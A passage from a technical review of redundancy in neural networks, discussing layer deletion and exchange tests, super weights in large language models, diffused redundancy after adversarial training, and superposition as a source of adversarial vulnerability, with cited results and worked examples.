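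Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, provide evidence for a simpler explanation. For each layer of a model, they trained a linear conversion from the residual stream to a prediction of the next token. The predictions tended to improve from layer to layer and converge smoothly on the final output. A conversion trained for one layer usually worked at nearby layers with only a modest loss.

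Neighbouring layers seem to make small improvements to the same running estimate and keep it in a similar format. Deleting a middle layer would skip one improvement but leave the next layer with input it can still use. The model could therefore tolerate the deletion even if no two layers did the same job.

### Four tests of whether layers are equivalent

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) distinguishes four tests that researchers often treat as interchangeable. The results below use KL divergence and perplexity. KL divergence measures how far the altered model's next-token probabilities are from the original's, and is zero if they are identical. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

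| Test | What the experimenter does | Result for layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Copies one layer's weights into the other's place | KL divergence of 0.036 in the worse direction |
| Exchange | Swaps the two layers | KL divergence of about 0.036 |
| Deletion | Removes layer 5 | Perplexity rises by 5.1% |
| Averaging | Merges both layers into one with averaged weights | Perplexity rises by 677.1% |

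The two layers look nearly equivalent on the first three tests but incompatible on the fourth. Averaging can fail even for layers that compute the same function. Suppose layer A has one unit that reads *p* and adds it to the output, and a second unit that reads *q* and subtracts it. Layer B has the same two units in the opposite order, so both layers compute *p* − *q*. In the averaged layer, each unit reads (*p* + *q*)/2 and has an output weight of zero, the average of +1 and −1, so the layer always outputs zero. Garcia similarly attributes the failure in GPT-2 Medium to layers that compute similar functions with different weights.

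Two layers can pass the replacement and exchange tests even when the network needs both. If two consecutive layers each double the signal, copying one over the other or swapping them changes nothing, but deleting one halves the output. Models that reuse one block at several depths pass both tests automatically. The exchange test is even easier to pass, because two layers that add unrelated contributions can also run in either order.

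In Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, exchanging two layers and replacing one with the other give very different results. Garcia tested 102 pairs of layers that were at most three positions apart and counted a pair as similar if the KL divergence was below 0.10. Eighteen pairs met this standard under exchange and none did under replacement. Exchanging layers 25 and 26 had little effect, with a divergence of 0.056, but replacing one with the other raised it to 0.334.

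Which layers look safest to delete also depends on the test. In Qwen3-8B, deleting layer 17, ranked safest by the exchange test, raised perplexity by 2.5%, while deleting layer 32, ranked safest by the replacement test, raised it by 11.2%. With three layers deleted, the increases were 10.2% and 48.1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests did about equally well, with increases of 40.3% and 39.1% for three layers. Across neighbouring pairs in Qwen3-8B, replacement scores tracked the damage from deletion more closely than exchange scores did (rank correlation 0.78, against 0.62), even though the layers they ranked safest were worse choices.

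Garcia argues that when two layers can run in either order, each one's contribution barely depends on the other's, so deleting the weaker one should do limited harm. This argument requires the weaker layer's contribution to be small, but doesn't require the layers to be duplicates. His results from training also count against the idea that the layers are copies. In Pythia-1.4B, the average gap between the replacement and exchange divergences grew from 0.034 before training to 0.403 at the end. He suggests that training gives layers functions specific to their position, which makes them harder to replace.

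### The choice of layers

Deleting several layers together can test whether they compensate for one another. In GPT-2 Medium, deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 separately raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%. If these effects were independent, they would multiply to an increase of about 18.0%, but deleting all three layers raised perplexity by 22.3%. Parallel pathways that can replace each other would produce such an excess. Garcia instead suggests that each deletion disturbs the input to later layers, which makes the next deletion more damaging. The figures fit both explanations, but the excess is small enough that any compensation between these three layers must be slight.

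The choice of layers makes a much larger difference. These are his results for Llama-3.1-8B, as increases over a perplexity of 8.31:

| Layers deleted, out of 32 | Safest choice tested | Random choice | Most harmful choice tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 20.2% | 24.1% |
| 3 | 28.3% | 40.4% | 489.5% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 142.1% | 764.7% |

Each random figure comes from a single draw, so it only roughly estimates the average. The most harmful choices are not worst cases, because they came from a method meant to find safe deletions. The method scores each layer by how much it changes the residual stream. It selected layers 2 to 6 because they change it little, but later layers evidently depend on those small changes. None of these deletions touched the first layer, and an attacker could presumably do more damage. In GPT-2 Medium, a selection designed to be harmful raised perplexity from about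 19 to more than 9,000.

A model can also lose an ability with little change in perplexity. Deleting layer 17 from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by only 2.5%, and the model kept 95.7% of its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test. But it kept only 74.9% of its accuracy on LAMBADA, which requires the model to predict the exact last word of a passage. A researcher who measured only perplexity or multiple-choice accuracy might have called the layer redundant.

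### Similar symptoms from damage to different layers

In *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added noise to weights instead of deleting layers. They damaged one layer at a time in the 40-layer language component of LLaVA-Vicuna 13B, a model that processes images and text. They then asked the model to name 175 line drawings from a test for aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke.

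The researchers damaged a layer by choosing a share of its units and multiplying each associated weight by 1 + *ε*, where *ε* is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. They varied *σ* from 1 to 2. At *σ* = 1, about 16% of the affected weights change sign, and at *σ* = 2, about 31% do. Combining 40 layers, 11 shares and 11 noise levels gave 4,840 versions of the model.

The researchers sorted the answers into types, such as related words, unrelated words and invented words. They then trained a second network to infer the damage from the answers. It predicted the share of damaged units fairly well, explaining 57% of the variance, and the noise level less well, explaining about 32%. It identified the exact layer in only 14.8% of cases (2.5% by chance), but came within five layers in 77.6% (27.5% by chance).

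Yang and colleagues also applied the damage inferred by the second network to a fresh copy of the model. The new errors closely matched the original pattern in 81.4% of cases, and they matched about as often whether or not the second network had predicted the correct layer. They tentatively call this functional redundancy across layers. They acknowledge that the recorded features of the answers may have been too limited to identify the layer, that their training procedure may have contributed to the result, and that one model cannot represent language models in general.

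The inference from similar errors to redundancy is also flawed, because damage to different parts can cause the same symptoms even if none of the parts has a substitute. In a chain of parts that are all necessary, for example, breaking any one of them stops the output in the same way. If the layers were redundant, damage to one would have little effect because others would compensate for it.

Location mattered to some extent. In a separate run, close matches fell from 79.9% to 62.8% when the researchers replaced the recovered layer with a random one, and to 42.4% when they replaced the recovered severity with an average. The first three layers were the easiest to identify, at 36.1%, compared with 12.3% for the long middle stretch. This is consistent with Lad and colleagues' view that the first layers have a distinctive role, and suggests that the middle layers do similar kinds of work.

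### One weight among billions

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports single weights, called super weights, whose removal does far more damage than deleting a typical middle layer. Llama-7B has one, in an early layer. The researchers compared zeroing it with zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights.

| Version of Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
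|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without the super weight, but with its main effect restored | 50.1% | 721 |

The super weight matters because it multiplies a very large activity. It sits in the final step of a feedforward layer, where each entry of the output is the sum of thousands of products of an activity and a weight. If 11,000 ordinary products have random signs and a typical size of 0.02, their sum will usually be around 2. If one further activity is 500 and its weight is 2, their product is 1,000, which determines the result. A weight of 3 that multiplies an activity of 1 adds only 3, so the most important weight need not be the largest.

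The worst-case bound that El Mhamdi and Guerraoui derived for lost neurons depends on the largest weight because they assumed that no activity exceeds 1. Without that assumption, losing a moderate weight can do the most damage.

This large product creates a very large value in one entry of the residual stream, which Yu and colleagues call a super activation. Skip connections carry it through all the later layers at the same magnitude. These connections let a network survive a missing layer, but they also spread the effect of one weight through the rest of the model. Removing the super weight shrinks the super activation by 75%, a common-cause failure for every later component that depends on it.

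*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* found that a few activations can be as much as 100,000 times larger than others and stay nearly constant whatever the input. Sun et al. describe these values as indispensable bias terms, constants that the rest of the computation relies on. The tokens where they occur also receive much of the model's attention.

A value that never changes carries no information about the input, so a measure of redundant information would not reveal its importance. Mean ablation would not reveal it either, because replacing a nearly constant value with its average changes almost nothing.

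In Llama-7B, removing the super weight makes common function words and punctuation more likely. The probability of "the" roughly doubles, and the probability of a comma rises about tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%.

Losing the super activation explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the super activation where it first appears, the model regained about 42% of the lost accuracy, but its perplexity stayed above 700. The weight also affects the stream at other token positions, which this repair did not restore.

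Other models have similar weak points. Yu and colleagues list between one and six super weights for each model they examined, most of them in early layers. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set the listed weights to zero in five models and confirmed the collapse in all five. Removing a single weight from Mistral-7B reduced its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, from 80.3% to 25.6%, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

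In five further models, they removed the two largest weights from the same type of matrix and saw no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal, but they also note that size alone is a poor way to find super weights, so the search may have missed some in these models.

The weakness can also extend beyond one weight. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) examines the effects of compressing a weight matrix into a simpler approximation. Restoring the super weight was necessary but not sufficient to recover the layer's normal activity, and a layer with no super weight was just as sensitive to the compression. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) examines larger components called "experts", which are alternative feedforward blocks in models that send each token through only a few of them. It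 reports that removing a very small set of critical experts significantly reduces output quality, particularly in mathematical reasoning.

In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, two neurons or fewer carried about half of a true-or-false verdict. Those neurons were critical to one task, while a super weight is critical to nearly everything the model does.

### Random and chosen faults

Tests that delete weights at random would almost never reveal a super weight. A random deletion of one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights has about a 1 in 7 billion chance of hitting the super weight. Even if each trial deleted 7,000 random weights, only about one trial in a million would include it. Deleting the super weight raises the model's perplexity by about 1,200, but this adds less than 0.0000002 to the average over all possible single deletions, so even a very accurate measurement of average damage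 would not reveal the worst case.

When weights fail at random, the chance of losing the super weight equals the share of weights that fail. Researchers avoid this problem in pruning experiments by choosing which weights to remove. Subramanian and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Jaiswal and colleagues that engineers can remove 30% to 50% of a pretrained model's weights without retraining it. That method removes the smallest weights, so the result is close to a best case, and random faults affecting the same share of weights could do much more damage.

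Retraining weights instead of deleting them can show the same contrast. Subramanian and colleagues retrained only 4,096 of the 1.3 billion weights in OLMo-1B. When they chose the weights that ranked highest in their search for super weights, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%. When they chose 4,096 other weights at random from the same type of layer, accuracy rose to 64.2%. This is weaker evidence than the deletion experiments, because the result for random weights comes from a single run and the two sets of weights may have changed by different amounts.

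Even a catastrophic fault can look moderate on a coarse test. Removing two super weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. ARC-Easy is scored by which of four fixed answers the model finds most likely, and a model that can no longer write sentences may still rank those answers correctly. Similarly, Llama-7B without its super weight scored 56.1% on Winogrande, where guessing gives 50%, but its accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

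These models tolerate the loss of thousands of large weights and, in many cases, a whole middle layer. However much of that tolerance comes from redundancy, it doesn't protect them from losing a part that has no substitute, such as the super weight. In principle, an engineer could add substitutes by splitting the neuron that feeds the super weight into ten identical copies that contribute equally. Losing one of the ten critical weights would then remove only a tenth of the original product, but an attacker who knew about the copies could still delete all ten.

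## Are networks with more redundant representations more robust to altered inputs?

Altering an image or a sentence leaves a network's units and weights in place but can change the activity of every unit. To test whether redundancy helps against this, researchers measure how redundant the network's representations are (the patterns of activity that inputs produce in a layer) and compare that with how robust the network is to altered inputs. They measure redundancy in several ways, and the answer depends partly on which measure they use.

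### Prunable units and linearly redundant units

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways a layer can have more units than it needs. A unit is prunable if removing it hardly changes the network's output, and linearly redundant if its activity is a weighted sum of the activities of other units in the layer.

They prove that a network can have either property without the other. As examples, take layers with two units, where the output has to be *x* and *z* is an unrelated signal.

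| What the two units carry | Output weights | Is a unit prunable? | Is a unit linearly redundant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* and *x* | 1 and 0 | Yes | Yes |
| *x* and *z* | 1 and 0 | Yes | No |
| *x* and *x* | 5 and −4 | No | Yes |

The last row is the unit that computed 5*a* − 4*b*, whose output went badly wrong when either copy was lost.

Casper and colleagues measure prunability in real networks by ablating random sets of units and estimating the largest share they can remove while 80% of test images keep their original label. They measure linear redundancy by counting the directions needed to explain 95% of the variance in a layer's activity. If a layer of 100 units needs only 30 directions, 70 units count as redundant.

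In almost all the image classifiers tested, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units and the number of linearly redundant ones. As networks with the same design and training data became wider, some gained mainly prunable units and others mainly redundant ones, depending on their initial random weights. A wide network can therefore contain many redundant units and still tolerate ablation only slightly better than a narrower one. Networks that memorised random labels also developed both kinds of unit, so neither kind is evidence that a network has learned anything useful.

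### How many units does a new classifier need?

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, measured redundancy by how well a classifier performs using only part of a layer. They used ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They randomly picked 20% of the 2,048 units in its last layer before the classifier and trained a new linear classifier to sort CIFAR-10 images using only those units. Its accuracy was within 5% of that of a classifier trained on the whole layer. They call the redundancy "diffused" because almost any random subset of that size works about equally well.

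Diffused redundancy is the largest fraction of a layer's units that can be removed at random while the remaining units still reach, on average, a chosen share of the whole layer's accuracy, such as 90%. The score for the same layer can vary widely by task. ResNet50 scores 0.90 on CIFAR-10, where about 205 units are enough, but only 0.20 on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, where about 1,640 are needed.

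Diffused redundancy also depends on layer width. When Nanda and colleagues tested versions of ResNet50 with narrower final layers, the redundancy gradually disappeared. When the layer had only eight units, the new classifier needed nearly all of them.

Nanda and colleagues train a new classifier for every subset, so these results are about the information available in a layer, not the stability of the original network. In the layer with output weights of 5 and −4, a new classifier that reads only the first unit would learn a weight of 1 and recover *x* perfectly, but the original readout would return 5*x*.

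The averages also don't show how unevenly the losses were spread. As Nanda and colleagues removed more units, most of the lost accuracy came from a few classes of image.

### Redundancy after adversarial training

Adversarial training is the standard way to make image classifiers resist attacks. At each step, the training program alters the images within a fixed limit to increase the network's error, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. The limit, or attack budget, applies either to the length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) or to the largest change in any pixel.

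Nanda and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks adversarially trained against image changes of length 3. Such a change, spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, would shift each colour value by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The adversarially trained ResNet50 had more diffused redundancy than the ordinary one on all four image sets. Another ResNet50, trained against changes of up to 4 on that scale in any pixel, generally had less diffused redundancy than the one trained with a limit on total length.

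They found the same pattern without training new classifiers, by testing whether pairs of images with similar activations in one random subset of units also had similar activations in another. In the adversarially trained ResNet50, two random subsets, each with a tenth of the layer's units, had a similarity score of about 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. In the ordinary network, the subsets had to be twice as large to reach a similar score. The two ResNet50s came from different sources, so their training may have differed in other ways. But the trend also held for other designs, including a wide residual network whose two versions came from the same source.

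Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, studied convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid showing how strongly the filter responds at each position. Carletti and colleagues grouped feature maps whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 and counted a map as redundant if it shared its group with another. The number of groups is the effective number of channels.

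They tested an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and the similar but harder CIFAR-100, limiting the total length of the attack to values from 0.5 to 4. On ImageNet, they tested four residual networks with limits of 0.5, 3 and 5, and VGG16 with a limit of 3. Networks trained to resist larger attacks generally had more redundant maps, and the effect was strongest in the larger networks.

However, their measure may overstate how much information the maps share. Activity in these maps is never negative, and cosine similarity does not subtract each map's average. For example, if two maps each have an average activity of 5 and vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 1, their cosine similarity is about 25/26, or 0.96. They count as redundant even though their variations are unrelated. Carletti and colleagues also found that adversarial training produces more maps that are active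 almost everywhere in every image, so some of the extra similarity may come from this constant activity.

The measures Nanda and colleagues used are less vulnerable to this problem, so the link between adversarial training and redundancy probably isn't just an artefact. But the two studies aren't fully independent, because both used adversarially trained ImageNet networks from the same public collection. No direct replication appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

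The closest recent work measures the stability of representations rather than their redundancy. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 48 small networks on handwritten digits, 45 of them adversarially, and measured how far an attack moved each network's internal representation. Of the three adversarially trained groups, the one that lost the least accuracy under the attack it had trained against also had the least stable representations.

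This mismatch arises mostly because the attacks differed in strength. One attack changed every pixel by the full limit, while another changed only the most influential pixel by that much and the rest by less. At the same limit, an ordinary network lost 23 percentage points of accuracy under the first attack and 5.5 under the second. When Ismalej and colleagues applied the stronger attack to both groups at the largest limit, the group with the more stable representations also lost less accuracy, 33 points compared with 72.

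### Copies and irrelevant information

*One Bit Matters* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2018) argues that adversarial examples exploit redundancy, and finds less redundancy in more robust networks. This seems to be the opposite conclusion, but the paper defines redundancy as information a network does not need, measured as the entropy of the features minus the entropy of the simplest features that predict the label equally well. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record a value, so a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit.

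Their small example is a network that decides whether two binary inputs are equal but also receives an irrelevant third input. They tried nine combinations of weights for the two connections from the third input. The network made no errors when both weights were zero, but with any other combination it was wrong on four or six of the eight possible inputs.

An irrelevant input is very different from a duplicate pathway. Suppose the label *y* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and compare a layer that carries *y* twice with a layer that carries *y* and an unrelated coin flip. The table also includes total correlation, the sum of the units' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, which is one of the measures in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*.

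| Measure | *y* and a copy of *y* | *y* and a coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly redundant units | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Diffused redundancy at 90% tolerance | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total correlation | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Redundancy as defined in *One Bit Matters* | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The definition in *One Bit Matters* ranks the two layers in the opposite order from the other measures. An exact copy of a unit adds nothing to the joint entropy because it contains no new information. If adversarial training makes units more alike without changing their individual entropies, total correlation rises and joint entropy falls by the same amount. The same network could therefore have both more similar feature maps, as Carletti and colleagues found, and lower entropy, as Wang, Friedland and colleagues found.

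The two studies also used different images. *One Bit Matters* trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR images, varying the proportion of adversarial examples to get different levels of robustness. It then estimated the entropy of the last layer's feature maps only on attacks that had fooled the network, whereas Carletti and colleagues used test images. As a network becomes more robust, attacks succeed on fewer images, and those images may be unusual. If attacks fool one network on 90 images out of 100 and another on 20, their entropies may differ because of the images rather than the networks.

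The different definitions are enough to explain how both findings could be true, but because of the choice of images, it is uncertain whether entropy also falls on ordinary inputs. Wang, Friedland and colleagues estimated total entropy, which also includes the information needed for the label. Applying both kinds of measure to the same networks and images would help settle the matter.

They also present a proof that adversarial examples can exist only if the features contain unnecessary information. The intuition is that the simplest sufficient features would be identical for an image and a harmlessly altered version of it, so any classifier that uses only those features would give both the same label.

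This argument works only if the altered images count as part of the data. In the earlier linear example, the sign of a pathway's score gave the right label on real data and carried no extra information. But an attacker could flip the sign with a small change to the input, mostly in a direction in which real data never vary. Features can therefore contain no unnecessary information about ordinary images and still be easy to attack.

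### Does the redundancy cause the robustness?

The correlation may arise because similar feature maps protect the output, much as repeated symbols protect a message in an error-correcting code. Carletti and colleagues looked for redundancy partly because of this analogy. But an attack on the image reaches all the maps. In the linear example, nine identical pathways were no harder to attack than one, and feature maps with a cosine similarity above 0.95 may be close to that case.

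To separate the effect of the features from that of the classifier, Carletti and colleagues also froze all the feature layers of adversarially trained networks and retrained only the final linear classifier on unaltered images. They then attacked the original and retrained networks with the attack budget used in adversarial training.

| Network and attack budget | Accuracy on ordinary images, before and after retraining | Accuracy under attack, before and after retraining |
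|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 88.3% → 88.8% | 68.3% → 67.2% |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, 3 | 59.3% → 67.7% | 22.9% → 8.7% |
| ResNet50 on ImageNet, 3 | 62.8% → 64.1% | 38.9% → 34.5% |

Accuracy under attack fell in every case but one, CIFAR-100 with a budget of 0.5, where it rose slightly. Retraining didn't change the feature maps, so their redundancy on any given image stayed the same. Redundant features are therefore not enough to make a network robust, because robustness also depends on how the classifier combines them. The experiment doesn't rule out that redundancy helps when the classifier is suitable.

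The extra redundancy also doesn't protect against every change to an image. When Carletti and colleagues added a coloured border to photographs, the adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a border five pixels wide, which covers less than 9% of the image, reduced their accuracy by more than twice as much. Carletti and colleagues think these networks rely more on simple cues such as colour. On CIFAR-10, some of them could guess an image's category from its average colour slightly better than chance.

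Alternatively, adversarial training may cause redundancy and robustness separately. It directly rewards correct answers on altered images, so it could make a network robust by changing the classifier's weights or which features the network uses, and redundancy could be a side effect.

More specifically, adversarial training may remove features that are useful but easy to manipulate, leaving fewer distinct signals in a layer of the same width. Suppose a layer has 100 units and an ordinary network uses them for 50 features, two units for each. If adversarial training removes 30 fragile features and spreads the other 20 over the whole layer, each now has five units. Redundancy has more than doubled, but the network is more robust because the fragile features are gone. This is the reverse of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

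This explanation fits the smaller effective number of channels in adversarially trained networks, and it could explain why entropy falls. But adversarial training can't have removed all the fragile features, because the retrained classifiers did better on ordinary images and worse under attack. They must have used helpful but fragile information that the original classifier made little use of. Adversarial training seems to change both which features a network has and how much the classifier relies on them.

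The existing evidence suggests that redundancy is more likely a side effect than a direct source of protection, though it may still play a smaller protective role. A better test would change redundancy without changing the rest of the training. Dropout seems poorly suited to this, because Nanda and colleagues found that it hardly affects diffused redundancy at strengths from 0.1 to 0.8. A penalty on correlations between units hardly affected it either.

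### Why robust networks may need more parameters

Adversarial training benefits more from larger networks than ordinary training does, which can look like further evidence that robustness requires redundancy. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, from their 2021 paper *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, offers a different reason. Suppose a network with *p* parameters closely fits *n* training examples with noisy labels, and each example consists of *d* numbers. Under certain assumptions about the data and the network, its output must somewhere change with the input at a rate of at least roughly

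√(*nd*/*p*).

A high rate means a small change to the input can change the output a lot. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so *nd* is about 154 million. Ignoring constant factors, a network with 1.5 million parameters would have a rate of at least about 10, and lowering the rate to 1 would require at least about 154 million parameters.

These parameters need not form duplicate pathways. A network could fit *n* well-separated training examples with one smooth bump for each, using *d* numbers to specify each bump's centre. It would have about *nd* parameters, but each bump would fit a different example, so deleting one would lose the network's answer near that example.

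Duplicating pathways also adds parameters without making the network smoother. Replacing each unit with ten copies, each with a tenth of the original output weight, does not change the network's response to any attack. The law gives the minimum number of parameters needed for a smooth fit, but reaching that minimum does not guarantee smoothness.

### Recovering from damaged text

Ordinary errors such as typos and missing words are a milder test than an attack. Garg and Beck (2026, *Spontaneous Context Restoration*) trained small transformers on undamaged number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then corrupted some of the numbers. They also tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions with missing, replaced or misspelled words, or with irrelevant sentences added. The models often still answered correctly, but accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased.

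To trace the recovery, Garg and Beck ran a model on damaged text and replaced its activity at certain token positions with activity from a run on the undamaged text. In the first layer of their ten-layer model, replacing activity at damaged positions changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as replacing it at undamaged ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, undamaged positions had the larger effect. In the last layers, nearly all of the effect came from the position where the model predicts the next number.

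Removing half or even all of the attention heads in one layer hardly affected recovery, on average across layers. So recovery does not usually depend on the heads of a single layer, though one layer could matter a lot without changing the average much.

Some of the redundancy that makes recovery possible is in the text itself. In a sequence that rises by 2 each time, any two intact neighbours reveal the step, so a model can ignore many damaged numbers without duplicate pathways. Garg and Beck also left the answer choices and other essential parts of the questions intact, but an attacker would have no reason to spare the most informative words.

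After the model trained further on moderately damaged sequences, Garg and Beck could corrupt 90% of the numbers, up from 40%, before its accuracy fell to 50%. Its accuracy on undamaged sequences did not measurably drop. The model became more robust without gaining any heads or layers.

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, tested whether the layers most disturbed by damaged text are also the best places to repair. They gave language models math word problems with typos, scanning errors and similar damage. At each layer, they measured how far the activity moved from normal and how many wrong answers became right when they restored the normal activity.

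Restoration worked reliably enough for a firm comparison in two of the five main models, Phi-3.5 and Llama-3. In both, restoration tended to help less at layers whose activity had changed more (rank correlation −0.72 to −0.88). Nearby layers behave alike, so each correlation is based on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations.

Labiosa and colleagues also trained small add-on modules to compensate for the damage. These did the most harm in the early layers, where restoring normal activity had helped most. Restoration gives later layers exactly their normal activity. An add-on module, however, also changes how the model processes undamaged text, and this affects every later layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, modules in layers 8 to 11 lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points. A layer's importance to a failure therefore does not reliably indicate whether extra components would help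 there.

Stable internal activity does not guarantee stable answers either. In Phi-3.5, later layers removed between a third and three fifths of the initial disturbance, whereas in Llama-3 most kinds of disturbance lasted until the final layer. Yet this suppression did not make Phi-3.5 more robust than Llama-3. When Labiosa and colleagues tried three further kinds of typing error, Llama-3 kept 87% to 90% of its originally correct answers and Phi-3.5 kept only 60% to 72%, even though activity in Llama-3's final layer had changed more than four times as much.

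## Does packing many features into few dimensions create adversarial weakness?

Adversarial training seems to leave image classifiers with fewer distinct signals, each carried by more units. In superposition, a layer instead stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a photograph, that the layer represents as a direction in its activity space, where each unit is one dimension. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this sharing makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. If they are right, spreading information over many units can make a network less robust.

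### Spread out but not spare

A distributed representation can lack spare copies. For example, a layer with two units might store one feature along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and another along (0.71, −0.71). Both units respond to both features, but if either unit is lost, no readout can recover the two feature values from the single number that remains.

These two features don't disturb each other because their directions are at right angles. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore define superposition by the features' directions, not by how many features a unit responds to. They require that the directions overlap and that a single readout still recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

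Overlap is unavoidable when features outnumber dimensions. Three features in two dimensions can at best sit 120 degrees apart:

*v*₁ = (1, 0), *v*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *v*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If the features have strengths *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, the layer's activity is *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + *a*₃*v*₃. A later unit reads feature 1 by multiplying this activity by *v*₁, entry by entry, and adding the products. Doing the same with any two different directions gives −0.5, so

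readout of feature 1 = *a*₁ − 0.5*a*₂ − 0.5*a*₃.

The last two terms are interference. Features 2 and 3 are each spread over both units, but neither has a backup. Losing the first unit erases feature 1, and losing the second makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable.

Interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually zero. When only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. Elhage and colleagues found that training produces this kind of packing only when features are sparse. One of their networks had two dimensions for five features, and it stored only the two most important features when all were usually active. When each was zero 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

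An attacker can produce combinations of features that ordinary inputs rarely contain. Suppose a later unit fires when the readout of feature 1 exceeds 0.5, and feature 1 has strength 0.7 while the other two features are at zero. Adding 0.25 to each of the other two lowers the readout to 0.45, so the unit stops firing even though feature 1 has not changed. If every feature had its own dimension, the same change would not affect this readout.

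The most efficient attack also weakens feature 1 itself. It changes the three strengths in the proportions −1, 0.5 and 0.5, which lowers the readout by √1.5, or about 1.22, per unit length of the change. Without overlap, the best attack would lower it by 1. In general, if *n* features with directions of length 1 share *m* dimensions, the square of this maximum drop averages at least *n*/*m* over the features, and exactly *n*/*m* if the directions are evenly spread. With 100 evenly spread features in 20 dimensions, the best attack is √5, or about 2.2, times as effective as it would be without overlap.

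Whether a changed readout produces a wrong answer depends on the arrangement. If the network picks the feature with the highest readout, the 120-degree arrangement always leads it to the strongest feature. The readout of feature 1 minus that of feature 2 is 1.5(*a*₁ − *a*₂), so feature 3 cancels out. Four features arranged as two opposite pairs can produce a wrong answer, because the readouts of features 1 and 2 are *a*₁ − *a*₃ and *a*₂ − *a*₄. With strengths of 1, 0.9, 0 and 0, the right answer is feature 1, but raising feature 3 to 0.15 lowers the readout of feature 1 to 0.85, and the network picks feature 2.

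### Vulnerability in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. They controlled superposition by varying the features' sparsity, since sparser features are packed more tightly. They attacked each network with input changes of up to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The *n*/*m* formula predicts this pattern if vulnerability is measured as squared error. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

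Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment to 30 sparsity levels, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Using the same kind of attack as Elhage and colleagues, they found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability. When they used an attack that follows the gradient of the error, vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a marked dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis do not know what causes the dip, but conjecture that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

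Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, so packing may not be the only cause of the trend. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should, if anything, make a network harder to attack. They also trained networks adversarially at the same sparsity levels, which lowered both superposition and vulnerability without changing the underlying data. But these networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so adversarial training must have improved something else too.

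Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, separated packing from sparsity. The inputs in their toy task are pieces of evidence for *k* classes, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses the evidence into *m* dimensions and then computes a score for each class. Because the right answer depends only on simple sums, the researchers could recalculate it after each attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the right answer.

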